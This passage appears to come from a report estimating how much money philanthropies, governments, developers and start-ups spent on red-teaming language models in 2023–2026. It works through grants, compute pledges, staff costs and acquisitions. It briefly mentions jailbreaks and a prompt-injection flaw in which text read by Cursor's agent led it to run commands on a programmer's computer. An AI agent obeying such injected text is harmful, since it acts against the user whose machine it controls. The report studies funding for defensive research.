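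The $5m Mercor has promised is partly in kind. According to Manifund, the awards cover researchers' hours, model usage fees, conference stipends and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Mercor sells that time to clients. If it values the time at its usual rate, which includes its margin, the awards cost it less than $5m.

The developer Thinking Machines Lab offers only credits. A safety project can receive up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested topics include improving a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive ones, so much of the work may have little to do with jailbreaks.

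### Why Nvidia's $250m stands apart

The largest pledge by far came from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use for AI. In October 2026 it promised British researchers computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia said it would provide $50m of computing time a year through cloud companies in the UK. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and some to projects at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The annual amount is more than half of the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget of about $88m.

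The $250m does not belong in a total of cash payments, even the part that goes to attack research, because it is the seller's own valuation of a gift, not money that researchers received. Suppose a cloud company charges $3 for an hour on a processor that costs it $1 to run and replace. A gift of a million hours is worth $3m at the list price but costs the company $1m. A university that receives the hours might have spent only $500,000 on computing if it had to pay.

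Nvidia's own cost is harder to work out because it delivers the computing through cloud companies. If Nvidia pays those companies for the hours, it spends cash, but some of it may come back when they buy more of its chips. The valuation may also go out of date, because computing usually gets cheaper. An hour that sells for $3 in 2026 might sell for $1.50 in 2031. If Nvidia values all five years at 2026 prices, the later years will look more generous than they are. If it promises $50m a year at each year's prices, researchers will get more hours each year for the same stated value.

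Records of use would be better evidence than the price. If a laboratory reported how many hours it spent generating attacks, an analyst could multiply that number by the cost of supplying an hour. Unused hours should count as zero, even though the $250m includes them.

The pledge is also small for this period because it came late. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* dates the announcement to 14 October 2026, so at most about $10m of the list value could fall within 2026. If 5% of that went to attack research, it would amount to $0.5m of support in kind. The 5% is a placeholder, because the research Nvidia is supporting includes robot safety as well as prompt injection against agents.

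### The sum of recorded payments

| Payment | Recorded sum | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public test (2025) | $0.055m | $0.055m | $0.055m |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | $5.0m | $0–$0.9m | $2.3m–$3.2m |
| AI Safety Fund, first round | $4.2m | $0–$1.4m | $2.1m–$4.2m |
| Total | $9.3m | $0.06m–$2.4m | $4.4m–$7.4m |

Counting every stated reward in the OpenAI programmes, one $25,000 win in Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all of Gray Swan's $300,000 would add about $0.5m. Adding Mercor's $0.1m as well would bring the high end of the narrow count to about $3m. The total could be higher still, because the table leaves out bounties from Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the fees that developers pay to individual red-teamers under non-disclosure agreements, which could total more than all the prizes.

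Developers and their co-funders have therefore paid outside researchers at least $9.3m. Of that, only Anthropic's $55,000 certainly paid for attacks on a language model, so that is the minimum for the narrow count.

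## What developers spend in-house

No large developer is known to publish a budget for safeguards or red-teaming. Developers have to announce the rewards they offer outsiders to attract participants, but they have no similar reason to publish what they pay their own red teams. An estimate of in-house spending therefore has to start from the number of people who do the work, what each of them costs, and the computing they use.

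### What the companies disclose

Anthropic did not disclose how much it was spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its planned public share sale, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The prospectus offered the best chance of finding a budget because it must describe the company's business, finances and risks to investors. About 80 of its 261 main pages covered risk factors. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety.

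Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing is preliminary, so later amendments are worth checking for a safety figure. However, American accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense, not to break it down by project. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta have published accounts for years, and each reports R&D as a single company-wide total.

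Safety documents don't help establish the cost either. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes tests and their results. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer watches for and what it will do if a model acquires them. California's law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to report what they spend.

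Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* covers the most useful disclosure so far. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that safety work had taken roughly 6% of its research computing during one week in July. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally.

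One week may not be typical of a year. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expected its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together, and that it planned to let outside evaluators check them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research relies more on people. Finding jailbreaks by hand is an example, because a skilled person can spend a week on it and use very little computing.

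### The 2023 estimate, step by step

The 2023 overview of AI safety funding, cited earlier for its grant totals, also estimates that the safety teams of four developers would cost about $32m a year to run if they were independent non-profits, with a range of $19m to $54m.

The method multiplies each safety team's size by the median salary and then by two. The doubling covers payroll taxes, health insurance, offices, travel and some computing. It is based on the tax returns of two non-profit research organisations, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills.

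| Company | Safety staff | Salary | Cost per person | Staff × cost | Overview's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $2.0m–$8.0m | $1.6m–$15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $3.0m–$12.0m | $2.9m–$20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.0m–$24.0m | $6.2m–$32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.5m–$4.5m | $1.2m–$5.5m |
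| Total | 25–95 | | | $12.5m–$48.5m | $19m–$54m |

Multiplying the midpoint of each team size, 60 people in all, by the cost per person gives $30.5m, close to the overview's $32m. The overview's ranges for single companies are mostly wider than those in the table, presumably because the author also varied the cost per person. Its range for the total is narrower than the sum of the four companies' ranges because the author used a simulation, and the four are unlikely to all be at the top or bottom of their ranges at once.

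The table uses $600,000 for twice Anthropic's median salary, but the correct figure is $720,000, which would raise the midpoint total to $33.5m. The choice of multiplier affects the total more. The 60 people's salaries add up to about $16.6m, so the total is $27m with the lower of the two non-profits' ratios and $55m with the higher one.

The $32m also covers all safety research, including interpretability and alignment. If 5% to 40% of it went to finding attacks, as assumed earlier for FAR.AI, the four companies together spent $1.6m to $12.8m on attack research in 2023. According to the overview, the full $32m is probably too low, because companies like OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

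### Newer headcounts and current pay

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, across companies, non-profits and universities. A reader commented that it probably left out dozens of organisations, and its author agreed to look at the ones named. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, at least twice the highest number in the 2023 overview.

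The growth analysis also estimates that technical safety staff increased by 21% a year. If the four companies' teams grew at that rate, their 60 people in 2023 would become about 106 in 2026. At the overview's average cost of about $510,000 per person, they would cost $54m a year.

Anthropic's growth suggests a much larger number. The overview gives the company 164 employees in 2023, of whom about 15% were safety researchers, using the midpoint estimate of 25. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the public filing, puts its staff at about 5,300 by the end of September 2026. If safety had kept its 15% share, Anthropic alone would employ about 800 safety researchers, more than the 2025 count for the whole world. That share has probably fallen, since a company that sells to many more customers hires mostly for sales, support and engineering. But the count may also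 miss people who build and test safeguards in product or security teams and don't call themselves safety researchers.

The cost per person has probably risen too. Job adverts give salaries but usually not the value of shares, which can be a large part of pay at a company whose valuation is rising quickly. Anthropic spent about $12.6bn on running its business in 2025, based on the revenue of nearly $4.6bn and operating loss of more than $8bn reported in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Computing took $7.3bn of that, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Dividing the remaining $5.3bn by the 5,300 employees of September 2026 gives roughly $1m each.

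The average workforce in 2025 was smaller, which puts the cost per employee above $1m, but the $5.3bn includes advertising, legal bills and other costs mostly unrelated to researchers' pay. A range of $0.6m to $1.5m per person is reasonable for 2026, with the overview's figure for Anthropic at the bottom. At $1m each, the 106 safety staff would cost $106m a year, more than three times the 2023 estimate, excluding any large computing bill.

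### People who attack, defend and enforce

A headcount of safety staff is only a starting point, because many of the same people attack the model, build its defences and deal with users who break the rules. If an engineer spends Monday looking for a jailbreak, Tuesday and Wednesday training a filter to block it, and the rest of the week reviewing accounts that tried something similar, the narrow count includes only Monday and the wide count includes the first three days. Neither includes the account reviews, because enforcing the terms of use is an operating cost. Payroll records show only the engineer's salary, and the company may have no record of how she divided the week.

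Even people inside a company can only guess the size of its attack team unless staff keep timesheets. For scale, Anthropic's February 2025 public test involved 3,700 expert hours, or about two people's work for a year at 1,800 hours each.

In August 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At $1m a year each, they would cost about $50m in the last four months of 2026. That $50m is not a budget for attack research, because security here largely means protecting the company's own systems and reliability means keeping the service running. Some of these engineers may go on to test models for prompt injection, and the time they spend on that would count.

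The price OpenAI paid for Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing models, is not a research cost. The salaries it pays Promptfoo's staff after the purchase are in-house costs, and the part that pays for finding new attacks belongs in the narrow count.

### Filters, safety compute and a pledge

Compute is the larger part of a developer's costs. Anthropic spent about $1.40 on compute in 2025 for every dollar it spent on everything else. Attack research uses compute when a program generates thousands of candidate jailbreaks, when researchers train a model to write them, and when another model grades the answers. AI agents that do research add to compute costs rather than payroll, so an estimate based on staff alone will miss more of the cost each year.

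Most of the safety-related compute probably goes to filters that check customers' messages. Anthropic reported in a paper that the filters it tested in early 2025 added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. Newer filters may need less compute. Neither count includes the cost of running these filters.

Safeguard classifiers, the filters that watch for misuse, can be expensive to run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers publish audited figures for how they use their compute. In their made-up example, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 4% to run safeguard classifiers. The classifiers therefore use 21% as much compute as serving customers, which is close to the overhead Anthropic measured. At that 4% share, Anthropic would spend $584m on classifiers in 2026 if its compute bill doubles from its 2025 level to $14.6bn.

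Larsen and Dean list the filters separately from R&D, as a count of research spending requires. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly wants companies to report safety R&D regularly and outside auditors to verify the reports. These reports would replace Anthropic's one-week sample with a series that others could trust. They would not separate attack research from other safety research, but the underlying logs might. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would record the user, model and purpose of each computing job, so an auditor could in principle add up the hours a red team used.

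The rules for sorting the jobs would still tend to understate attack research. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Training an agent to resist prompt injections makes it both safer and more useful, so the attacks written for that training could be counted as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the line can't be drawn exactly and would rather label too much work as capabilities than too little. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That suits their purpose of slowing AI development, but it leaves out researchers who write jailbreaks by hand.

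A promise of compute is weaker evidence of spending than a measurement. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, for research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It gave no dollar value, and it disbanded the team in May 2024. The team worked on alignment rather than attacks on existing models, so the compute would have added little to the narrow count even if OpenAI had delivered all of it.

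The 20% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's figure was a share of the compute it had secured by one date, while Anthropic's is a share of the compute it used for research in one week. A company that had secured $1bn of compute and promised 20% of it over four years would owe $200m, or $50m a year. If its yearly compute bill then grew to $10bn, that $50m would be 0.5% of the bill.

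Long contracts with cloud companies are commitments too. According to the Wall Street Journal's report on the draft prospectus, Anthropic has agreements to pay about $450bn over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Only what it pays by December 2026 falls within the period. If a red team uses processors that Anthropic has already paid for and would otherwise leave idle, the extra cost of an experiment is close to zero. The estimate below uses the average cost, because Anthropic bought the capacity partly for its researchers.

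### One developer in 2026

Anthropic is the best example because it has published the most relevant figures. The calculation below covers calendar year 2026 and uses the narrow count.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who test safeguards or look for attacks | 10 | 100 |
| Part of their time spent on new attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Cost per person | $0.6m | $1.5m |
| **Staff cost** | **$3.0m** | **$75m** |
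| Total compute spending | $14.6bn | $20bn |
| Part used for research | 50% | 70% |
| Part of research compute used for safety | 6% | 6% |
| Part of safety compute used for new attacks | 1% | 10% |
| **Compute cost** | **$4.4m** | **$84m** |
| **Total** | **$7.4m** | **$159m** |

Anthropic measured only the 6% itself, and that figure comes from one week. The compute total has some support, because the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent $7.3bn. The low estimate doubles the 2025 amount, and the high estimate allows for faster growth in the second half of 2026. The research share is a guess, though its high estimate is close to the 68% that the two R&D categories make up in Larsen and Dean's example.

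The low headcount is within the range of six to fifteen estimated earlier for the UK AI Security Institute's misuse team, and a developer with 5,300 employees is unlikely to have a much smaller group. The high headcount is about 2% of the company. The assumption that staff spend half their time on attacks matches the mix of topics the UK team has published on. Five full-time people work about 9,000 hours a year, roughly two and a half times the hours experts spent on the February 2025 public test.

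Two guesses, the red team's headcount and its share of safety compute, account for most of the gap between $7.4m and $159m. The high total falls to about $92m if the team has 10 people instead of 100, to about $83m if 1% of safety compute goes to attacks instead of 10%, and to about $16m if both are true. Anthropic would therefore improve the estimate more by publishing these two figures than by publishing its full accounts.

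Safety compute may be more than 6% of research compute in a typical week, because Anthropic counts dual-purpose work as capability work. But doubling the percentage would raise the low total only to about $12m and the high total to $243m. Counting the $584m for running the filters as research would be a larger error, making the narrow count about 5 to 80 times too high.

The calculation for the wide count uses 50 to 250 people working full-time on attacks, defences and tests of dangerous capabilities, and 10% to 50% of safety compute. That gives $30m to $375m for staff and $44m to $420m for compute, or $74m to $795m in total. The high end is less than 4% of the $20bn compute bill alone.

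### The same developer since 2023

Anthropic was much smaller in the earlier years. For 2025, the estimate uses its known compute bill of $7.3bn in place of the 2026 figures and assumes half as many staff as in 2026. For 2023, it counts 5% to 40% of the overview's $6.2m to $32m for all of Anthropic's safety research as attack research, or 30% to 90% in the wide count. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so the table assumes that spending grew by the same factor from 2023 to 2024 as from 2024 to 2025.

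| Year | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.3m–$12.8m | $1.9m–$28.8m |
| 2024 | $1.1m–$29.5m | $8.4m–$99m |
| 2025 | $3.7m–$68m | $37m–$341m |
| 2026 | $7.4m–$159m | $74m–$795m |
| Total | $12.5m–$269m | $121m–$1,264m |

About three fifths of the narrow total falls in 2026, at both the low and high ends of the range, so errors in the early years have little effect on the total. These figures exclude the bounties and grants counted earlier, but may include some of the staff time Anthropic spent running its bounties.

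Multiplying the table's figures by the number of large developers would not give a reliable total. OpenAI and Google may spend as much as Anthropic or more, but companies that release models with few safeguards have less reason to pay people to break those safeguards. Anthropic has also presented itself as a developer that puts safety first, so its 6% may be higher than its rivals' share, but no rival has published a comparable figure.

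## Investment in commercial red-teaming firms and their revenue

Model developers buy some of their testing from specialist firms, as do banks, retailers and other companies that build products on language models. Start-ups in this business announce each funding round to attract customers and staff, but they rarely publish what they earn or spend. The public record therefore mostly covers money that isn't research spending, such as investors' payments for shares and the prices larger companies paid to acquire the firms.

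### The firms

The dataset on the history of AI safety lists about $268m of investment in five start-ups. The eleven firms below raised about $440m between them.

| Firm | Capital raised | Latest known round | Buyer and price | Place of attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5m | $60m, 2024 | Palo Alto Networks, 2025, $634.5m | One product of several |
| Irregular | $80m | 2025 | None known | Mostly tests of hacking ability |
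| HiddenLayer | $56m | $50m, 2023 | None known | One product of several |
| Robust Intelligence | $44m | $30m, 2021 | Cisco, 2024, undisclosed | Sold alongside filters |
| CalypsoAI | Over $40m | 2025, undisclosed | F5, 2025, $145.2m | Sold alongside filters |
| Gray Swan | At least $40m | $40m, 2026 | None known | Main business, with filters |
| Lakera | $30m | $20m, 2024 | Check Point, 2025, about $190m | Sold alongside filters |
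| Promptfoo | Over $23m | $18.4m, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026, undisclosed | Main business |
| Mindgard | At least $8m | $8m, 2024 | None known | Main business |
| SplxAI | At least $7m | $7m, 2025 | Zscaler, 2025, undisclosed | Main business, with monitoring |
| Chatterbox Labs | Under $1m | Not stated | Red Hat, 2025, undisclosed | Main business |

The funding totals for Irregular, HiddenLayer, Robust Intelligence, Lakera and Mindgard come from the companies' own announcements. The table omits Haize Labs, another red-teaming start-up, because its total is unconfirmed.

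The last column is a judgement based on product descriptions, because these firms don't publish sales by product. Protect AI started with security for machine learning in general and bought its attack product. According to KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs*, it acquired SydeLabs, a start-up whose software combined a library of known attacks with an AI agent that ran them, and sold the result as Recon. Lakera sold one product for testing a system before release and another for blocking attacks on it afterwards, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* (2025). CalypsoAI's platform likewise combined red-teaming with live defences and automatic enforcement of a customer's security rules, according to SecurityWeek's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI for $180 Million* (2025).

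Even a firm that sells only testing does little attack research for most of its customers. Promptfoo's software, for example, runs automated attacks as part of a customer's release process, repeating the same kinds of test each time the product changes. These runs are routine testing, and only writing new attacks for the software counts as attack research.

Novee sells automated penetration tests of ordinary software. In March 2026 it added tests of applications built on language models, according to Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* (2026). Its researchers had also found a way to influence the text read by the AI agent in Cursor, a code editor, and through it to run commands on the programmer's computer. Finding that flaw counts as attack research, while scanning a customer's chatbot for similar flaws counts as testing. Both are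 a sideline to the business that Novee's investors funded, so the table leaves Novee out.

Armadin is a clearer exclusion. It sells AI agents that look for weaknesses in a customer's systems as hackers would, and it has raised $445m, according to Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026). The agents attack ordinary networks, so the work doesn't involve making a language model break its developer's rules. Counting Armadin as "AI red-teaming" would double the table's total.

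### Why purchase prices are not research spending

When a company buys a start-up, the money goes to the start-up's shareholders. Paladin Capital Group (2025), an investment firm, had supplied over $27m of the $40m or more that CalypsoAI raised, so a large part of the sale price was the firm's return on that investment. The capital raised earlier had already paid the researchers' salaries. Adding the capital raised to the three known sale prices gives about $1.4bn, most of which never paid for any work.

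Companies listed on a stock exchange have to divide the price of a large purchase among the things they bought. Palo Alto Networks (2025), an American security company, divided its $634.5m for Protect AI as follows:

| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | $515.8m | 81% |
| Developed technology | $70.0m | 11% |
| Cash that Protect AI still held | $50.5m | 8% |
| Other debts, less other assets | −$1.8m | 0% |

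Goodwill is what a buyer pays above the value of the assets it can identify. Palo Alto Networks attributed it mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the benefits it expected from combining the two companies' products. The $70.0m for technology looks closer to a research cost, but it is an estimate of the software's value on the day of the sale. Protect AI may have spent more than that to write it, or much less.

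CalypsoAI's price presents a different problem because its buyer published two figures. F5 (2025), which makes products for managing and securing internet traffic, announced a price of $180m in September 2025. According to F5's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it paid $145.2m in cash when the deal closed later that month. F5 did not explain the $34.8m gap. The larger figure may have included share awards for staff who stayed, which accountants treat as future pay. Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5m of such awards to Protect AI's people and counted only $27.1m of them in the purchase price.

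The gap between the press and company figures was even larger for Lakera. SecurityWeek reported an estimated price of $300m when Check Point, an Israeli security company, announced the deal. Check Point (2026) later reported a price of about $190m, net of the cash it acquired. Lakera had raised about $30m, so its cash can't account for the whole $110m gap. The estimate may also have included share awards, or it may have been wrong.

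### From capital raised to research cost

Capital raised is a better starting point than price, because a start-up does eventually spend most of it. Getting from capital to attack research takes four steps:

Attack research = capital × part spent in the period × research share × attack share of research

The first adjustment subtracts unspent money. Protect AI had raised $108.5m and still held $50.5m when Palo Alto Networks acquired it, so it had used $58m. If it used that money over the two and a half years before the sale, it spent about $1.9m a month more than it earned, and at that rate the remaining cash would have lasted another 26 months.

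That pace fits a common rule of thumb that a round of investment lasts a start-up two to three years. The rule gives a rough estimate of spending for firms whose balance sheets aren't public. Promptfoo raised $18.4m in July 2025 and agreed to be bought by OpenAI eight months later, in March 2026. At two to three years per round, it would have spent between $4.1m and $6.1m of that money by then. Adding the $4.6m or so it had raised before, which it would already have spent, gives a total of $8.7m to $10.7m.

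The research share is the fraction of a company's costs that goes to developing its products. Investment announcements suggest it is well below one. Protect AI planned to spend its $60m round on sales and customer support as well as research, according to The CyberWire, and Gray Swan (2026) listed its sales operation first among the uses of its $40m. SVDaily's *Promptfoo Rakes In $18.4 Million Series A* (2025) mentions only the team and the platform as uses of the money, though a growing team includes salespeople.

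Palo Alto Networks, a mature company, spent $528m on research and development in the three months to October 2025, or 24% of its total costs of about $2,165m. A young firm with few customers probably spends a larger share on building its product, so the calculation uses a range of 25% to 60%.

The share of research spending that goes to finding new attacks is the least certain part of the estimate. It might be 5% to 25% for firms that sell a broad security platform, since most of their engineering concerns filters, dashboards and links to customers' other software. For firms whose main business is testing, 20% to 60% is plausible. The lower range is used for Irregular because it mainly tests what models can do, and those tests belong in the wide count.

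Multiplying the two shares gives 1.25% to 15% of spending for the platform firms and Irregular, and 5% to 36% for the testing specialists.

| Firm | Investors' money spent in 2023–2026 | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $58m | $0.7m–$8.7m |
| HiddenLayer | $50m | $0.6m–$7.5m |
| Irregular | $33m–$50m | $0.4m–$7.5m |
| Lakera | $19m–$23m | $0.2m–$3.5m |
| Robust Intelligence | $15m–$18m | $0.2m–$2.6m |
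| CalypsoAI | $13m–$27m | $0.2m–$4.1m |
| Promptfoo | $9m–$11m | $0.4m–$3.9m |
| Gray Swan | $8m–$12m | $0.4m–$4.2m |
| Mindgard | $5m–$8m | $0.3m–$2.9m |
| SplxAI | $1m–$2m | $0.1m–$0.7m |
| Total | $211m–$259m | $3.5m–$45.6m |

The count for each firm stops at its sale. CalypsoAI raised about $27m after 2020, and F5 recorded $14.2m of tangible assets, net of debts, when it bought the company. CalypsoAI had therefore spent between about $13m, if all of those assets were unspent cash, and the full $27m, if none were. This range excludes the $13m it raised in 2020, because the company probably spent most of it before 2023 and before language models were its main focus.

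The firm that raised $108.5m and sold for $634.5m accounts for at most $8.7m of attack research. The wide count also includes research on defences and the testing itself, but not sales or administration, so a reasonable range is a fifth to two thirds of the ten firms' spending, or $42m to $173m.

The method can overstate or understate research spending. Protect AI used some of its money to buy SydeLabs, the start-up behind Recon, and that payment went to SydeLabs' owners. Firms also spend revenue from customers, which the table leaves out. The most extreme case is Chatterbox Labs, which raised less than $1m in the fourteen years before Red Hat bought it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat acquires AI security startup Chatterbox Labs* (2025). Something other than investment, presumably sales, must have funded most of its work.

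### What is known about revenue

None of the announcements includes a revenue figure, only numbers of customers or users, which are hard to convert into revenue. Promptfoo reported over 100,000 developers in 2025, but they used its free tools, and it had been selling a paid version for only about a year. Gray Swan reported more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and counted 11 recent system cards that cite its work. Developers can cite a benchmark without paying much for it, so citations are not a measure of revenue.

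The buyers' accounts contain better evidence. F5 reported that CalypsoAI's revenue was not material to F5's results, but this sets only a loose upper limit because F5 has sales of over $3bn. F5 also disclosed that it took on $789,000 in deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid or owe for services they haven't yet received, from CalypsoAI and three other companies it bought that year combined.

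If all their customers paid a year in advance and renewed at different times of year, the four companies would hold about half a year's fees for undelivered work at any time. Their combined sales would then be about $1.6m a year. If customers paid each quarter, the same balance would imply about $6.3m. Actual sales could be higher, because the balance excludes work billed after delivery, but the $145.2m price clearly reflected hopes for future sales more than current ones.

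Palo Alto Networks' accounts support the same conclusion for Protect AI. The company valued the customer relationships it acquired with a set of IBM security products in 2024 at $464m, but for Protect AI it recorded no value for customers, only for technology.

Government contracts are a small part of the record. The one with the clearest price is the €1.8m weapons lot in the European Commission's tender. A group led by a non-profit won it.

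The main official study of the wider market, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and about £1bn in economic output. AI assurance means any tool or service for checking that an AI system is trustworthy, including bias audits, certification and help with legal compliance. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it, and the rest included consultancies and large technology companies. The £1bn is therefore a poor guide to spending on red-teaming, and the share that went to red-teaming can't be calculated from it.

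Forecasts by vendors and market researchers are even weaker evidence. Both benefit from large numbers, since vendors want investment and market researchers sell their reports to vendors. Their definitions also tend to be broad. "AI security" can cover attacks on AI as well as AI that attacks or defends ordinary networks, as Armadin's does.

Some of the forecasts don't measure spending. When SplxAI raised $7m, it was promoting a prediction that a third of business applications would include AI agents by 2028, according to Help Net Security's *SplxAI raises $7 million to provide security for agentic AI* (2025). That prediction could help estimate how many applications might need testing, but not what the tests would cost. SplxAI also promoted its product by claiming that manual testing costs five times as much as automated testing. If so, customers who switch could run the same tests for a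 fifth of the money, and spending could fall while testing grew.

### One fee in three records

Money that a developer pays a testing firm can appear in three places: the developer's costs, the firm's revenue, and the firm's research budget. Suppose a developer pays $2m for tests of a new model, and the firm uses the money like this:

| Use of the fee | Amount | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
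| Running established attacks on the model | $1.0m | $0 | $1.0m |
| Finding new attacks on the model | $0.3m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Developing attack methods for all clients | $0.3m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Sales and administration | $0.2m | $0 | $0 |
| Profit | $0.2m | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2.0m | $0.6m | $1.6m |

The correct narrow count is $0.6m, the firm's research budget, and it goes under the firm because its staff do the work. Adding the developer's cost ($2m) and the firm's revenue ($2m) would wrongly give $4.6m.

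Now suppose the firm also spends $1m of its investors' money to develop new attacks. That $1m didn't come from the developer, so there is no overlap, and the narrow count rises to $1.6m. A loss-making firm's costs equal its revenue plus the investors' money it spends, and the conversion above covers only the investors' money.

The figure for fee-funded work therefore has to come from either the testing firms or their customers, and neither group publishes it. At the shares in the example, every $10m that developers and other customers pay testing firms would add $3m to the narrow count and $8m to the wide one. Leaving the fees out makes the total too low by that amount, but counting them twice would be a worse mistake.

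These figures overlap slightly with the previous estimates, because the earlier figure of $1m per Anthropic employee includes whatever the company paid to firms such as Gray Swan. The $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's 2026 contest does not need to be subtracted, because the table of firms counts investors' money, not revenue.

### After a takeover

Seven of the eleven firms now belong to larger companies. From the day of each sale, the firm's costs disappear into its buyer's accounts.

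Protect AI's finances disappeared from public view fastest. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of the company on 22 July 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-Q* (2025) covers the three months to the end of October, and its note on acquisitions discusses only a later and much larger deal. The filing reports research and development as a single line of $528m. If Protect AI's team kept spending $1.9m a month, it would account for about 1% of that line, too little for an outsider to detect. F5 likewise reports its whole business as one segment, so it gives no separate figures for CalypsoAI.

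Share awards give a partial record of Protect AI's costs after Palo Alto Networks bought it. Of the $106.5m awarded, $79.4m was for work its staff had yet to do. Palo Alto Networks' awards generally vest over four years, which would put about $28m of the $79.4m between the sale and the end of 2026, before any salaries. At its old rate of $1.9m a month, Protect AI would have spent about $33m over the same period, so the team probably costs at least as much as before. At the proportions used earlier, $33m would add $0.4m to $4.9m to the narrow count. The table leaves this out because a buyer can move researchers to other products without announcing it.

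Promptfoo's case is different because its buyer, OpenAI, is a model developer. Neither company disclosed the price, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The only public indication is a reported valuation of $86m after the 2025 funding round, which Kovacs cites from the data company PitchBook in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* (2026). OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. An estimate of spending on attack research based on the headcount of OpenAI's safety teams could easily miss the work of Promptfoo's staff.

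Some of the work may stay publicly visible as code. OpenAI said it would keep improving Promptfoo's free tools, and Red Hat planned to release Chatterbox Labs' software under an open licence in the longer term. Outsiders can count the new attacks added to such tools, but not how many hours went into developing them.

New American accounting rules will require Palo Alto Networks to break down its expenses in more detail from its 2028 financial year, but by type, such as pay and depreciation. Investors will learn how much of its research expense went on salaries, but still not which products the staff worked on.

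## A worked estimate of the total

Adding the five kinds of spending gives a central estimate of about $150m for the narrow count from 2023 to 2026, and about $960m for the wide count. Both totals are this report's own calculations from the figures in the preceding sections. Most of the money is estimated in-house spending by developers, the kind of spending with the fewest records.

### The table

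The recorded floor is money that a named body has reported paying or awarding for work that clearly belongs in the count. It excludes pledges because they may not be paid in full. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that collapsed in November 2022, pledged about $160m at its launch and paid out $18.7m, according to the dataset *A genealogy of AI safety*.

The low and high columns add up the ranges from the earlier sections. The central figure is the geometric mean, √(low × high), which is above the low by the same factor as it is below the high. For governments, $21.7m is about 2.7 times $8.1m, and $58.1m is about 2.7 times $21.7m. The geometric mean suits ranges that come from multiplying guessed shares, because such guesses tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. Simple midpoints would give a narrow total of $490m, more than three times as much.

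All figures are in millions of dollars. The decimals let readers check the sums and don't reflect the accuracy of the estimates.

| Source | Narrow: floor | Low | Central | High | Wide: floor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 0 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 17 | 31 | 54 |
| Governments | 0 | 8.1 | 21.7 | 58.1 | 0 | 109 | 163 | 245 |
| Developers' outside payments | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
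| Developers' in-house work | 0 | 12.5 | 100.4 | 807.0 | 0 | 121 | 677 | 3,792 |
| Investor-funded firms | 0 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 45.6 | 0 | 42 | 85 | 173 |
| **Total** | **0.06** | **30** | **150** | **950** | **0.3** | **293** | **962** | **4,272** |

The narrow floor is the $55,000 that Anthropic paid after its public test in February 2025. The wide floor adds the Purdue and Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative grants. The estimate can show zero where money was spent. For example, the UK AI Security Institute certainly pays people to attack models, but it publishes only its total budget.

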